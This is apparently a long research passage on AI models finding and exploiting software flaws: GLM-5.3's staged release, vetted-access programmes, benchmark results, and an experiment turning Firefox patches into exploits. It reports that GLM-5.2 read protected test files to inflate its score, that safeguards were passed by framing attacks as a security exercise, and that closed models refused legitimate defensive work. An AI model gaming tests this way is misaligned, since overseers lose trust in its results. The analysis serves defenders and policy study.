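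Vetted partners seem to have had exclusive access only very briefly. By 18 August, *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article by the Italian IT firm noze, described the model as usable through an API. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that before the weights were released, subscriptions started at $18 a month. For most of the two weeks, then, an attacker could also use GLM-5.3, though Z.ai screened requests and monitored the model's work. The DeepLearning.AI article also reports that the weights of the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash were already out. Anthropic later used that smaller model to build a Chrome exploit for about $20.

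Z.ai published the full weights on 28 August. noze's *GLM-5.3*, a follow-up from early September, gives the date as 25 August, which would shorten the wait to 11 days. The Interconnects index gives 4 September, which must be too late because *GLM-5.3* also reports 94,403 downloads by 2 September. By then other people had made compressed copies that run on less hardware, and one set had 74,544 downloads.

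There is little evidence that defenders achieved much in those two weeks. On the day of the announcement, Z.ai opened a public register of flaws found with its models that already had more than 2,400 entries. Four days later it had 2,436, of which 2,383 were still secret. Most of the searching had therefore happened before the delay began. The security firm Clouditera had submitted 56 per cent of the findings, and laboratories at Tsinghua and Nankai universities and the firm nsfocus had submitted many of the rest. An entry can stay secret after a repair, so it is impossible to tell from the register how many flaws were still unrepaired when the weights came out.

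Two weeks is short compared with the time maintainers normally get. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026), a coordinator for several large software projects writes that they keep reported flaws secret for at most 90 days, and that their processes are already "bursting at the seams". Such a project, if it received a report on 14 August, could keep the flaw secret until 12 November. The weights came out with 76 of those days left, and anyone could then run the same model on the same code. Evaluation can also take more than two weeks. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2, the previous model, 22 days after that model's release.

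The delay may have been more useful for the safeguards. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026) repeats Z.ai's explanation that it spent the time on safety evaluation and hardening. But Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports benchmark scores and testing methods without describing what the safety evaluation found or what the company changed. Two of the three protections Z.ai announced, screening requests and monitoring the model's work, operate in its own service and don't come with the weights. Users can undo the third, which was training the model to refuse malicious tasks. Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over how people modified or used the published model.

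The licence adds only one restriction, which is that a company with total revenue above $10 billion over 12 months must pass a Z.ai security review before selling access to the model. This covers the largest cloud providers but exempts smaller hosts, where an attacker may expect less scrutiny.

Z.ai's two-week delay made up about a tenth of the 143 days between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3. The delay set a useful precedent for Chinese developers, but it was too short for most repairs, and defenders had the head start to themselves only briefly.

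### Closed models for selected defenders

Anthropic and OpenAI give defenders a head start with models whose weights they do not plan to publish. Under Project Glasswing, launched in April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations, including Apple, the security firm CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own code. In *Beyond Glasswing*, the AI policy researchers Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) explain that these partners were chosen because much of the world's software depends on them, so one repair by them can protect people outside the project.

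OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme is broader. According to daily.dev's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, individuals can verify their identity, companies can apply for whole teams, and OpenAI invites some researchers to a more advanced tier. The programme launched with $10 million in credits for using OpenAI's models on open-source software and critical infrastructure. OpenAI later added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model adapted for defensive work, and has limited its Daybreak model to trusted partners.

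| | Z.ai, GLM-5.3 | Anthropic, Project Glasswing | OpenAI, Trusted Access for Cyber |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who gets special access | Launch partners and verified users | A small group of selected organisations | Verified individuals, approved companies and invited researchers |
| When special access ends | When the weights are public, after about two weeks | No planned release of weights | No planned release of weights |
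| Control over misuse | Until the weights are public | For as long as Anthropic runs the model | For as long as OpenAI runs the model |

A closed programme can give its members a much longer head start. Glasswing's first partners could use Mythos Preview for more than four months before GLM-5.3 became public. An open-weight developer can run a similar programme only until it publishes the model's weights.

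Defenders also become dependent on the developer that controls access to the model. In June 2026, Anthropic abruptly suspended access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, citing a US export-control directive, as South China Morning Post's *Zhipu AI's stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source* reports. A security team that had built its work around either model would have needed a replacement at once. Restricted access also makes it difficult for outsiders to check whether a model is as powerful as its developer says, as Ee and Kraprayoon point out.

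### Who gets access and who doesn't

Glasswing's first members were mostly large US companies. Ee and Kraprayoon contrast them with hospitals, utilities and port authorities, which run critical systems but have too few security staff and a lot of old equipment. Many of these organizations have been fairly safe until now because human attackers were scarce and had better targets. Cheap automated attacks could quickly remove that protection.

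Z.ai uses this exclusion to argue for open weights, saying that small security teams and open-source developers should not have to depend on a few closed providers for advanced tools. Refusals by closed models are another common complaint. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* reports that several security officers were frustrated because leading closed models would not help them, and that Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 during a break-in after US models had refused. Giving verified users access with fewer refusals could solve much of this problem without publishing any weights, but only for people the provider is willing to verify.

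Ee and Kraprayoon also want wider access but think access by itself achieves little. A water company that receives a login to a powerful model still needs somebody who can check the model's findings and install the fixes without interrupting the water supply. They propose that governments first choose which defenders to help, then pay for tools that fit those defenders' equipment, and then send engineers to install them. They give the example of UPGRADE, a US programme that is spending more than $40 million on tools that find and repair flaws in hospital systems. One of its teams is building a digital replica of a hospital's systems to test the tools without endangering patients.

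A developer deciding whom to help first can reach many organisations by admitting security and cloud companies that each protect thousands of customers. The security company Zscaler, for example, joined OpenAI's programme and plans to build GPT-5.4-Cyber into its products, as Hwang reports for the Korean outlet Digital Today. A hospital that buys those products can benefit without applying to the programme. Alternatively, the developer can start with the organisations where a successful attack would do the most damage, such as power and water companies. Starting with the security and cloud companies is probably better for the first weeks, because they already have the staff to use a new model. But this does nothing for organisations that can't afford their products, which need direct help before an equivalent open-weight model appears.

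Publishing the weights would give all of these organisations access, but it wouldn't provide the staff or the tools, and it would end the head start. The case for wider access therefore supports expanding the closed programmes early more than it supports publishing the weights early.

### Who pays for the preparation

A rule that permits riskier releases in more resilient societies can shift costs from developers to everyone else. If hospitals pay for better backups and volunteers repair more software, society can absorb more risk, and the rule lets a developer publish a more dangerous model without having contributed to either. The hospitals then need to spend more to be as safe as they were before the release. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that open weights move the burden of managing risk onto users and communities. They also say that nobody has settled who is responsible when someone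 modifies a published model to do harm.

Even well-meant use of these models creates work for others. noze describes a search in which AI agents produced 759 crashes in 60 software projects, from which people confirmed nine previously unknown flaws. Checking the crashes takes skilled people's time, and there were about 84 for each confirmed flaw.

Some developers already contribute voluntarily. Thinking Machines has promised grants for safety research, and Z.ai offers scans to open-source maintainers. But a scan that finds flaws without fixing them can add to the maintainers' backlog. In the discussion that Stanley joined, Lucas Holt asked people who publish flaws found with AI to have the AI write a possible patch as well, and Stanley agreed. This would return some of the work to the people who create it, although maintainers would still have to test the patch.

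Another reply is that open weights make up for the harm they enable, because defenders get a capable model that they can adapt and run themselves. This helps a security company or a well-staffed bank. But a clinic without technical staff faces the same attackers and may never use the model, so a gain for society as a whole doesn't compensate everyone who is harmed.

Supporters of open release can also point out that closed developers create problems for others. Glasswing's discoveries create work for maintainers, and criminals sometimes get past the safeguards on closed models. Holding back one open-weight model may also achieve little if a rival publishes a similar one a month later. That is a fair defence of releasing Inkling, which was no more dangerous than models already available. It is a weaker defence of releasing GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench in Z.ai's own tests,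 while the best earlier open-weight model in the comparison scored 32.2 per cent.

None of these replies justifies letting a developer treat other people's defences as grounds for releasing a model while paying nothing towards them. Resilience could still be a legitimate criterion if developers counted only independently checked defences and paid for the extra work their own models created. For GLM-5.3, Z.ai would have had to pay people to verify the flaws in its register and help maintainers repair the serious ones before it released the weights.

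## Using open-weight models to find and repair software flaws

A defender with a capable model still has to turn its output into working repairs. The systems that do this follow similar steps, and the model does only some of them. Open-weight models can already be useful in these systems, but the best closed models find considerably more flaws.

### From source code to a tested repair

Suppose a hospital's software uses a free library to open scanned images, and the library's maintainers want to check it for flaws. Their system first chooses which code to examine. It might scan the whole library before a new release, but only the new code and whatever depends on it after a small change. The model reads that code and flags possible flaws, for example that a damaged image could make the library write outside the memory reserved for it.

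The proposal may be wrong, so the system tries to confirm it in a test environment, an isolated copy of the software. It opens many test images and watches for crashes. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes seven systems that combine language models with fuzzers, which are programs that run software on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. In most of them, the fuzzer can use even the model's failed attempts as starting points. A crash that happens every time is good evidence of a flaw. Some flaws, such as a missing permission check, never cause a crash and need a test written for them.

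Many inputs can trigger the same flaw. One of the seven systems, Lacrosse, produced more than 1,200 crashing inputs for a single flaw before it ran out of resources and crashed. To remove duplicates, a system can group crashes by where in the code they happened and report each group once.

The model then looks for the cause and writes a repair. The system checks that the software still builds, that the test images no longer crash it, and that the project's own tests still pass. If a check fails, the model gets the error message and tries again.

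A repair can pass all these checks and still be wrong, for instance if it stops the crash by rejecting valid images. In an example Anthropic published, Claude found a real bug in the numerical library NumPy but proposed an incorrect fix. Zhang and colleagues had two reviewers check repairs from two AI agents by hand. Running the models cost about $341, and the checking took two person-weeks.

People also have to decide which flaws to repair first. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026), outside security firms confirmed 1,726 of the 1,900 Mythos Preview findings they reviewed, although those findings were probably better than average. The model was much less reliable at rating severity, and overrated 13 of 27 flaws that had public identification numbers. It rated one flaw in a program called Temporal Server critical, but the maintainers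 rated it low because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. A model can't determine from source code alone how an organisation has set up its systems.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year contest to find out whether software could find and repair flaws without human help. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final in August 2025. The finalists' systems ran for about 143 hours on real open-source projects in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws.

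The systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They submitted repairs in 45 minutes on average. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and wrote repairs for 11 of them. In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams had found 37 per cent of the planted flaws and repaired 25 per cent.

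These totals combine the results of all seven systems, but a defender would usually run only one. NYU Tandon's *Alum-run cybersecurity company Trail of Bits wins big* reports that Buttercup, the security firm's second-place system, found 28 flaws and repaired 19.

DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that its figure of about $152 per task is the cost of a successful submission, which could be a repair, a test input that proved a flaw, or a verdict on somebody else's report. The teams spent $359,000 altogether, or about $6,600 for each of the 43 planted and 11 real flaws they repaired, though much of the money went on seven teams working on the same flaws.

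Reliability largely decided the ranking. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points to Trail of Bits' 219.4, mostly because its system kept running after close competitors' systems had stopped. Zhang and colleagues found that a system that reliably applied only basic techniques would have finished in the top three. An ordinary fuzzer could find 30 of the 40 flaws in C programs under laboratory conditions, but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs, where language models helped more.

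DARPA's contest is weak evidence about open-weight models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave the teams credits for their models. Third-placed Theori mainly used Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. DARPA required all seven teams to release their systems as open-source software, and four did so on the day of the results, but anyone who downloads one still needs a model to run in it. Five of the seven systems use a component that can send requests to different providers, which should make it fairly easy to switch to an open-weight model, but the results may be worse.

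The teams have done much of the known work with these systems since then. DARPA set aside $1.4 million in prizes for using them on important software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database engine SQLite, and had earned $830,000. Trail of Bits has also worked with the US health department on medical devices. It had to build a new system because device software typically comes without readable source code. Theori has signed agreements with fewer than five operators of critical infrastructure. Some operators believe their own staff are sufficient, and others want the help but can't get permission to use it.

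### How well open-weight models find flaws

Tests of flaw-finding usually report precision and recall. Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real, and recall is the share of real flaws that the model reports. Suppose a program has 20 real flaws, and a model reports 10, of which 8 are real. Its precision is 8/10, or 80 per cent, and its recall is 8/20, or 40 per cent. F1 combines the two:

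F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.8 × 0.4 / 1.2 = 53 per cent

F1 is closer to the lower of the two numbers than their simple average, which is 60 per cent here. A model therefore can't get a high score by reporting only the one flaw it is sure of, or by reporting everything.

Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (June 2026) tested models on insecure direct object references, which are access-control flaws in which an application gives a user a record without checking that the user is allowed to see it. These flaws are hard to find because the error is a missing line of code. GLM-5.2, given only a prompt and the code, achieved an F1 of 39 per cent at about $0.17 per flaw found. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, scored 37 per cent at best, using Opus 4.6. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, warned that the results came from a single run on one kind of flaw.

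The lead did not last. Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results* (2026) reports an August round in which GLM-5.2 scored 26.8 per cent. If a model's score can change by 12 points between rounds, a two-point lead means little. The table shows some of the August results.

| Model | Weights | F1 | Precision | Recall | Cost per real flaw found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
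| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 65.6% | 74.1% | 58.8% | $0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Closed | 48.0% | 78.8% | 34.5% | $0.08 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 36.9% | 76.3% | 24.4% | $0.33 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 26.8% | 82.6% | 16.0% | $0.23 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 23.8% | 81.6% | 13.9% | $0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 23.6% | 68.0% | 14.3% | $1.04 |

The open-weight models were usually right when they reported a flaw, but they missed at least three quarters of the flaws. GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed model, found more than twice as many flaws as the open-weight GLM-5.2, at about a third of the cost per flaw.

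The models rank differently on other benchmarks. CyberGym tests whether models can find known vulnerabilities. Axios reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on it in Z.ai's tests and beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities. Defenders should test models on code like their own before choosing one.

A team could also run a cheap model many times. Semgrep's technology chief, Drew Dennison, told SC Media that ten runs of a cheap model can beat one run of an expensive model, and recommended using several models. His company's evidence supports this only partly. Semgrep's *Grounded or Gamed?* (2026) covers five scans per model of the hardest codebase in its benchmark, which had 27 real flaws. Kimi K2.7 found about 16 per cent of them in an average scan and 26 per cent over all five. But pooling the results of five models added only one flaw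 to Kimi's total, and all five missed the same 19. The models tended to find the flaw in code for downloading files, a textbook example, but miss the same mistake in code for documents. Opus 5 was not in that test and might have found more.

Even so, imperfect tools can remove many flaws over time. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had fixed two or three hundred bugs with several AI tools before Mythos Preview examined the code. Mythos Preview reported five vulnerabilities and the maintainers accepted one, which was of low severity, according to Elektroniktidningen's *Enklare AI-verktyg hittar samma buggar som Mythos*. curl also has an unusually thorough security programme, so other projects may not get the same result.

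### What the surrounding software adds

A harness is the software around a model that selects the code the model sees, gives it tools and processes its answers. In Semgrep's June test, Opus 4.8 scored 28 per cent in Claude Code and 53 per cent in Semgrep's own harness, and GPT-5.5 went from 20 to 61 per cent. Semgrep's harness first lists the places where an application accepts requests, then directs the model to each one, so the model can check whether a particular piece of code verifies the user's permission without first having to search a large codebase.

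In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini tested eight models in a harness from their company, Hacktron, which sells security tools. The target was Fider, an open-source application for collecting user feedback, whose maintainers had recently patched 15 flaws. The patches came out after the models' stated training cut-offs, and the models had no internet access, so they were unlikely to know the answers. The weighted score counts severe flaws more heavily.

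| Model | Weights | Harness | Flaws found, of 15 | Weighted score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | Hacktron | 11 | 89% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | Hacktron | 11 | 77% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Closed | Hacktron | 9 | 77% |
| DeepSeek V4 | Open | Hacktron | 8 | 69% |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | Hacktron | 7 | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | Closed | Hacktron | 6 | 46% |
| Kimi K2.7 | Open | Hacktron | 6 | 46% |
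| MiniMax M3 | Open | Hacktron | 3 | 20% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | Codex (OpenAI) | 7 | 49% |
| Opus 4.8 | Closed | Claude Code (Anthropic) | 5 | 43% |

DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 had higher weighted scores in Hacktron's harness than GPT-5.5 had in OpenAI's general coding tool. But the harness helped Opus 4.8 very little, and scores within it ranged from 20 to 89 per cent, so the choice of model also mattered a great deal. GPT-5.5 and Gemini found a critical flaw that could let someone take over an account without logging in, but every open-weight model missed it. The test covered one small application, which Hacktron had already used to compare its harness with competitors' products, and the scores do not account for false alarms.

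Semgrep and Hacktron both benefit commercially if customers believe the harness matters more than the model. Iozzo's *Harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap* also found that a good harness closed most of the gap between open-weight models and Opus.

Anthropic, which sells models, has found that a model can find many more bugs when given better information. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test on 21 known logic bugs, which are cases where a program breaks a rule it is supposed to follow. Claude Mythos 5 found 11 by reviewing the code, and 20 when the researchers also told it the rule each bug broke.

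Better models also reduce the need for a harness. Opus 5 scored 65.6 per cent in August with only a guided prompt, slightly more than the best harnessed model had scored in June. But a security team that has to use open-weight models can't control when stronger ones are released, so its time is probably best spent improving its harness and writing down the rules its software should follow.

### Running the model on one's own hardware

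Self-hosting matters most to organisations that can't send their source code to anyone else. The security consultancy SRLabs ran a small open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on a Mac laptop to examine a financial application and a voting application. The model produced about as many findings as much larger cloud models, and no source code left the laptop. Its findings may not have been as accurate, however, and SRLabs concluded that local models work best combined with cloud models.

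A self-hosted model also removes dependence on a provider. Pedhapati and colleagues worry more about a closed model that quietly does security work worse than about one that openly refuses it, because the user may not notice the difference. US models openly refused to help Hugging Face with a break-in, and it then used GLM-5.2. A team with the weights can also fine-tune the model on its own code and on flaws it has repaired. Iozzo's results suggest that such training can matter. GLM-5.1, which has the same base model as GLM-5 but different further training, matched Opus in his tests.

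The main cost is hardware. GLM-5.2 uses only about 40 billion of its roughly 750 billion parameters for each token, but the machine needs enough memory to hold all of them. The developer okuvshynov, in *GLM 5.2*, found the model far too slow on his own equipment and paid a hosting company instead. That is often sensible, but it means sending the code to an outside company again. Semgrep's $0.17 per flaw is based on the model's usage price. Self-hosting could cost much more if a team scans its code once a month and leaves expensive chips idle the rest of the time.

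Self-hosting also leaves the team responsible for the model's quality. Z.ai disclosed that GLM-5.2 cheated more than its predecessor during training, for example by reading protected test files to raise its score. A team that asks such a model for repairs should keep the tests where the model can't read or change them. GLM-5.2 may also be worse at repairing flaws than at finding them. CAISI found that it scored well below Opus 4.6 on a software-engineering test that CAISI had created to avoid questions the models might have seen. The Semgrep and Hacktron tests did not cover repairs.

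### Proving that a flaw is absent

Scanning can't show that the image library has no flaws left, because nobody can test every possible image. Formal verification can rule out a whole class of flaws by proving mathematically that the code meets a specification, a precise statement of what the code must or must not do. For example, the specification might be that the library never writes outside its memory, whatever image it opens. A small program called a proof checker then checks every step of the proof.

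Writing such proofs by hand can take experts years. Language models suit the work because their mistakes do little harm. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. A defender therefore doesn't need to trust the model that wrote the proof, which is useful if the model is an unfamiliar one from the internet.

In October 2026 Anthropic and the verification firm Theorem announced proofs for 123 open-source libraries. Claude turned the libraries' existing fuzz tests into specifications and proved that 239 entry points, the places where a program calls into a library, would not crash under stated conditions. The proofs came to about 180 million lines, far too many for people to read, and a separate tool, Rocq, checked them, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*. Claude also found and repaired flaws that years of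 testing had missed. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory.

The guarantees cover only single-threaded programs for RISC-V chips in a simulated Linux environment, while most servers and phones use other chips. Programs can also have flaws in parts that a proof does not cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (jmason, 2026) relays a test in which a verified program ran 105 million times without a memory error in the application's own code. The tester still found two bugs, both in parts that the proofs did not cover.

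Someone also has to write the right specification. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, notes that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use a program. A proof about memory, for example, would not reveal the access-control flaws in Semgrep's tests. To rule those out, the developers would have to state exactly who may see which records, which takes knowledge of the organisation as well as the code.

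Open-weight models have apparently not yet produced proofs on this scale. Even leading models struggle with whole programs. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 43 software projects and asked them to write the code and prove that it met every specification. The best agent completed 27 projects, and 10 were not completed by any agent. If open-weight models trail in this work by the same four to seven months as in hacking, one could match Anthropic's October result between late February and late May 2027. But those estimates come from different tasks, so the real lag could be longer.

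Having an open-weight model matters less for proofs than for scanning, because a library needs only one proof. If Anthropic publishes a proof written by a closed model, anyone can check it, and it protects everyone who uses that version of the library on a system it covers. When the maintainers change the code, though, they may need a new proof, which requires either continued access to the closed model or an open-weight model that can do the same work.

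## Getting security fixes to users before attackers exploit them

A repair protects a machine only once that machine is running it. Suppose a model finds a flaw in the image library that the hospital's software uses. Whoever ran the model reports the flaw privately to the library's maintainers, a practice called coordinated disclosure. The maintainers triage the report by checking whether the flaw is real, how serious it is and whether somebody has already reported it. They write and test a repair, publish it in the source code and include it in the next release. The hospital's supplier then has to build that release into its product, and the hospital has to install the updated product.

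Someone who finds a security flaw usually keeps it secret for 90 days or until a patch is available, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). During that time, an attacker has to discover the flaw independently. Once the maintainers publish the fix, anyone can compare the old code with the new and see what was wrong. The patch gap is the time between when the fix is published and when it reaches users' machines. AI lengthens the period of secrecy by producing more reports than maintainers can handle, and it makes the patch gap more dangerous by helping attackers work out the flaw from the fix.

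### Where the queue forms

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its models have found in open-source software. The security firm VulnCheck analysed the 2 November 2026 version in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) gives the full breakdown.

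| Status | Findings |
| --- | --- |
| Not yet in the ledger | 30,617 |
| In the ledger, not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Total | 37,966 |

The largest backlog is of possible flaws that have not yet been reported to maintainers. By 8 October, Anthropic had more than 29,000 possible flaws, but its reviewers had checked only about 6,000 of them by hand. The backlog of reported flaws awaiting fixes is also growing. In early September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 2,096 reported flaws that Anthropic had not marked as fixed. Two months later there were more than twice as many, while the number marked as fixed had risen only from 202 to 217.

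Anthropic has started to shorten its own queue of reports by passing more of the checking to maintainers. It has sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked to receive all reports in bulk, and it now offers a scanner whose results maintainers check themselves. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, received 45 reports and had assessed 34 by early November, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, and he had confirmed six as low in severity. Anthropic puts its share of correct findings at 94.2 per cent, but that figure doesn't cover the unchecked reports that maintainers like Stenberg now receive. In June, the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, noted that the rate of security reports to curl had already doubled in a year.

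Serious flaws take about two weeks on average to fix, according to Mynavi News' *AnthropicのAI「Claude Mythos」、1カ月で1万件超の脆弱性発見 修正作業追いつかず* (2026). Z.ai's ledger listed 2,436 flaws in 269 projects in August, or about nine per project. A maintainer who received nine serious reports on the same day and fixed them one at a time would need about 18 weeks, about five weeks longer than the 90 days for which flaws are usually kept secret. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*.

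A project with paid staff can do much better than one run by volunteers. According to heise online's *As many Firefox vulnerabilities closed in April*, Mozilla fixed 423 flaws in Firefox in April 2026, when about two dozen a month had been normal until recently. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* warns other teams that they may have to put everything else aside to do the same, but a volunteer with a day job can't do that.

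To limit the time it spends on bug reports, Mozilla now pays rewards only for those with a simple test case that reproduces the problem, according to its security blog, Attack & Defense. It also gives its own automated tools seven days to find a new flaw first, because outside researchers were often reporting the same flaws at about the same time. Such duplicate reports weaken the case for the custom of keeping flaws secret for 90 days. In The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, the security researcher Himanshu Anand argues that the custom rests on the assumption that the person who reports a flaw is probably the only one who knows about it. That assumption fails if several people run similar models on the same code.

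### What the ledgers measure

By November, Anthropic had marked about 0.6 per cent of all its findings as fixed. Among findings it had reported to maintainers, excluding those withdrawn or marked as duplicates, the figure was about 4 per cent. The second figure is the fairer measure of maintainers' work, since they can't fix flaws they don't know about. But it can fall just because Anthropic reports flaws faster. It fell from about 9 per cent in September, although maintainers didn't undo any repairs in that time.

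The number marked fixed also depends on how promptly Anthropic updates its ledger. Garrity found that the company published the ledger on 22 May and didn't update it until early September. The 15 fixes since then may therefore be an undercount, although the queue would still be long if the true number were ten times higher. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger also leaves out flaws that Glasswing partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products. VulnCheck's figures are therefore good evidence of a backlog in open-source projects, but not a reliable measure of what Glasswing has achieved as a whole.

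According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), the main number in Z.ai's ledger counts flaws identified, so it would keep rising even if nobody fixed any of them.

Counts of published flaws have a similar weakness. Firefox 159 fixed 167 flaws, 108 of them of high severity, according to Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi* (2026). But Mozilla used to group many of the memory flaws it found itself under one public ID number and now gives each its own, so the total isn't directly comparable with those for earlier releases. Software makers also don't have to publish an ID number for flaws they discover internally, according to Braun and Kerschbaumer's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (2026). A company can therefore appear less secure because it looks harder for flaws and discloses more of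 them.

Neither ledger's totals show how long it takes to repair a serious flaw after it is reported, or how long the repair then takes to reach the hospital's computers. The Atlantic Council wants AI companies to publish combined figures on how quickly maintainers respond, which they could do without revealing any individual flaw. A flaw is normally called "fixed" once a repair exists, but attackers can still use it against anyone who hasn't installed the repair.

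### From published fix to attack

An N-day is a publicly known software flaw that some users haven't patched, and a zero-day is one that the software's maintainers don't know about. N-days are often easier to exploit because the fix shows where the mistake is. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Anthropic's models could turn such fixes into exploits. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox fixes. It also built eight exploits for flaws in the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public, and the slowest took about 5.7 hours. The cost was roughly $2,000 per exploit.

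Criminals couldn't simply sign up for Mythos Preview. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, October 2026) reported an Epoch AI experiment that tested whether the open-weight GLM-5.3 could do similar work.

Mozilla publishes security fixes in Firefox's source code before it ships them, and describes them as ordinary improvements. Researchers gave GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox, a few simple tools and the information that was public on the day of that version's release. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached users. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), the model then worked without help and had to identify which changes were security fixes and which of those it could exploit. To succeed, it had to build a web page that could read a file from the computer of anyone who opened it.

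GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions of Firefox that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attempt was limited to 48 hours, and the fastest success took 12 hours. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The whole project cost more than $100,000, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. A criminal wouldn't need to spend that much, but their first attack would probably cost more than $1,000, because that figure assumes the setup already works.

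The published fixes were not always enough. All the attacks on the most recent versions also used a second flaw, which Mozilla didn't yet know about. The model found this flaw again in every attempt, and without it had only limited control over the browser. Ament and colleagues reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. They expect the fix to make similar attacks harder but haven't established whether GLM-5.3 can still break the new version.

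Because of the second flaw, the six successes out of six count for less than six independent confirmations would. The versions came out within weeks of each other, share most of their code, and in the later cases had the same hidden weakness. The experiment is strong evidence that an open-weight model could break Firefox cheaply that autumn, but weaker evidence that a published fix will be enough by itself next time. However, anyone else with GLM-5.3 might also have found the second flaw before October.

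The same approach failed against Google's Chrome after about $100,000 of computing. The researchers don't treat this as evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger model might succeed. Kumari describes a Chrome exploit that Anthropic produced with GLM-5.3-Flash, which supports their caution, although Anthropic had told the model which flaws to use.

No provider's safeguards stopped the experiment, including Z.ai's own. The researchers had presented the task as a security exercise, as an attacker could.

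Real attackers are doing this too. In November 2026, Google described a tool it had found on an unprotected server. The tool compared versions of popular website software from before and after security fixes, wrote attacks and launched them at sites that hadn't updated. It ran around the clock, and no human approved the attacks. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* reports that the tool used several language models, some running on the operator's own computers. At least some were therefore probably open-weight.

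### How long a user is exposed

Firefox used to have a major release every four weeks, with one smaller scheduled release in between. Meehan (2026), in *Weekly Firefox dot release schedule starting with Firefox 151*, announced weekly releases in May. Suppose a fix appears in the public code just too late for this week's release, and an attacker starts work on it immediately. The attacker can use the finished exploit until the user installs the next release, so the user is exposed for:

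exposure = release interval + delay in installing − time to build the exploit

If the exploit takes two days and the user installs the next release immediately, the exposure is 7 + 0 − 2 = 5 days. If the exploit takes half a day, the exposure is 6.5 days. The table shows the exposure for different release intervals and installation delays.

| Release interval | Delay in installing | Exposure, two-day exploit | Exposure, half-day exploit |
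| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 28 days | None | 26 days | 27.5 days |
| 14 days | None | 12 days | 13.5 days |
| 7 days | None | 5 days | 6.5 days |
| 7 days | 3 days | 8 days | 9.5 days |
| 7 days | 30 days | 35 days | 36.5 days |
| 1 day | None | None | 0.5 days |
| 1 day | 30 days | 29 days | 30.5 days |

Releasing security fixes weekly instead of monthly shortens exposure by three weeks, both for users who install them promptly and for users who wait a month. But users who wait are still exposed for about five weeks, and even daily releases would leave them exposed for about a month.

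These figures assume the worst timing. A fix that appears halfway through the week leaves a user who updates promptly exposed for only 1.5 to 3 days. But new fixes appear all the time. If an attacker could build a new exploit after every weekly release, as Epoch AI did for six versions, a user who always updated at once would be exposed for 5 to 6.5 days of every week, and one who always waited two days or more would always be exposed.

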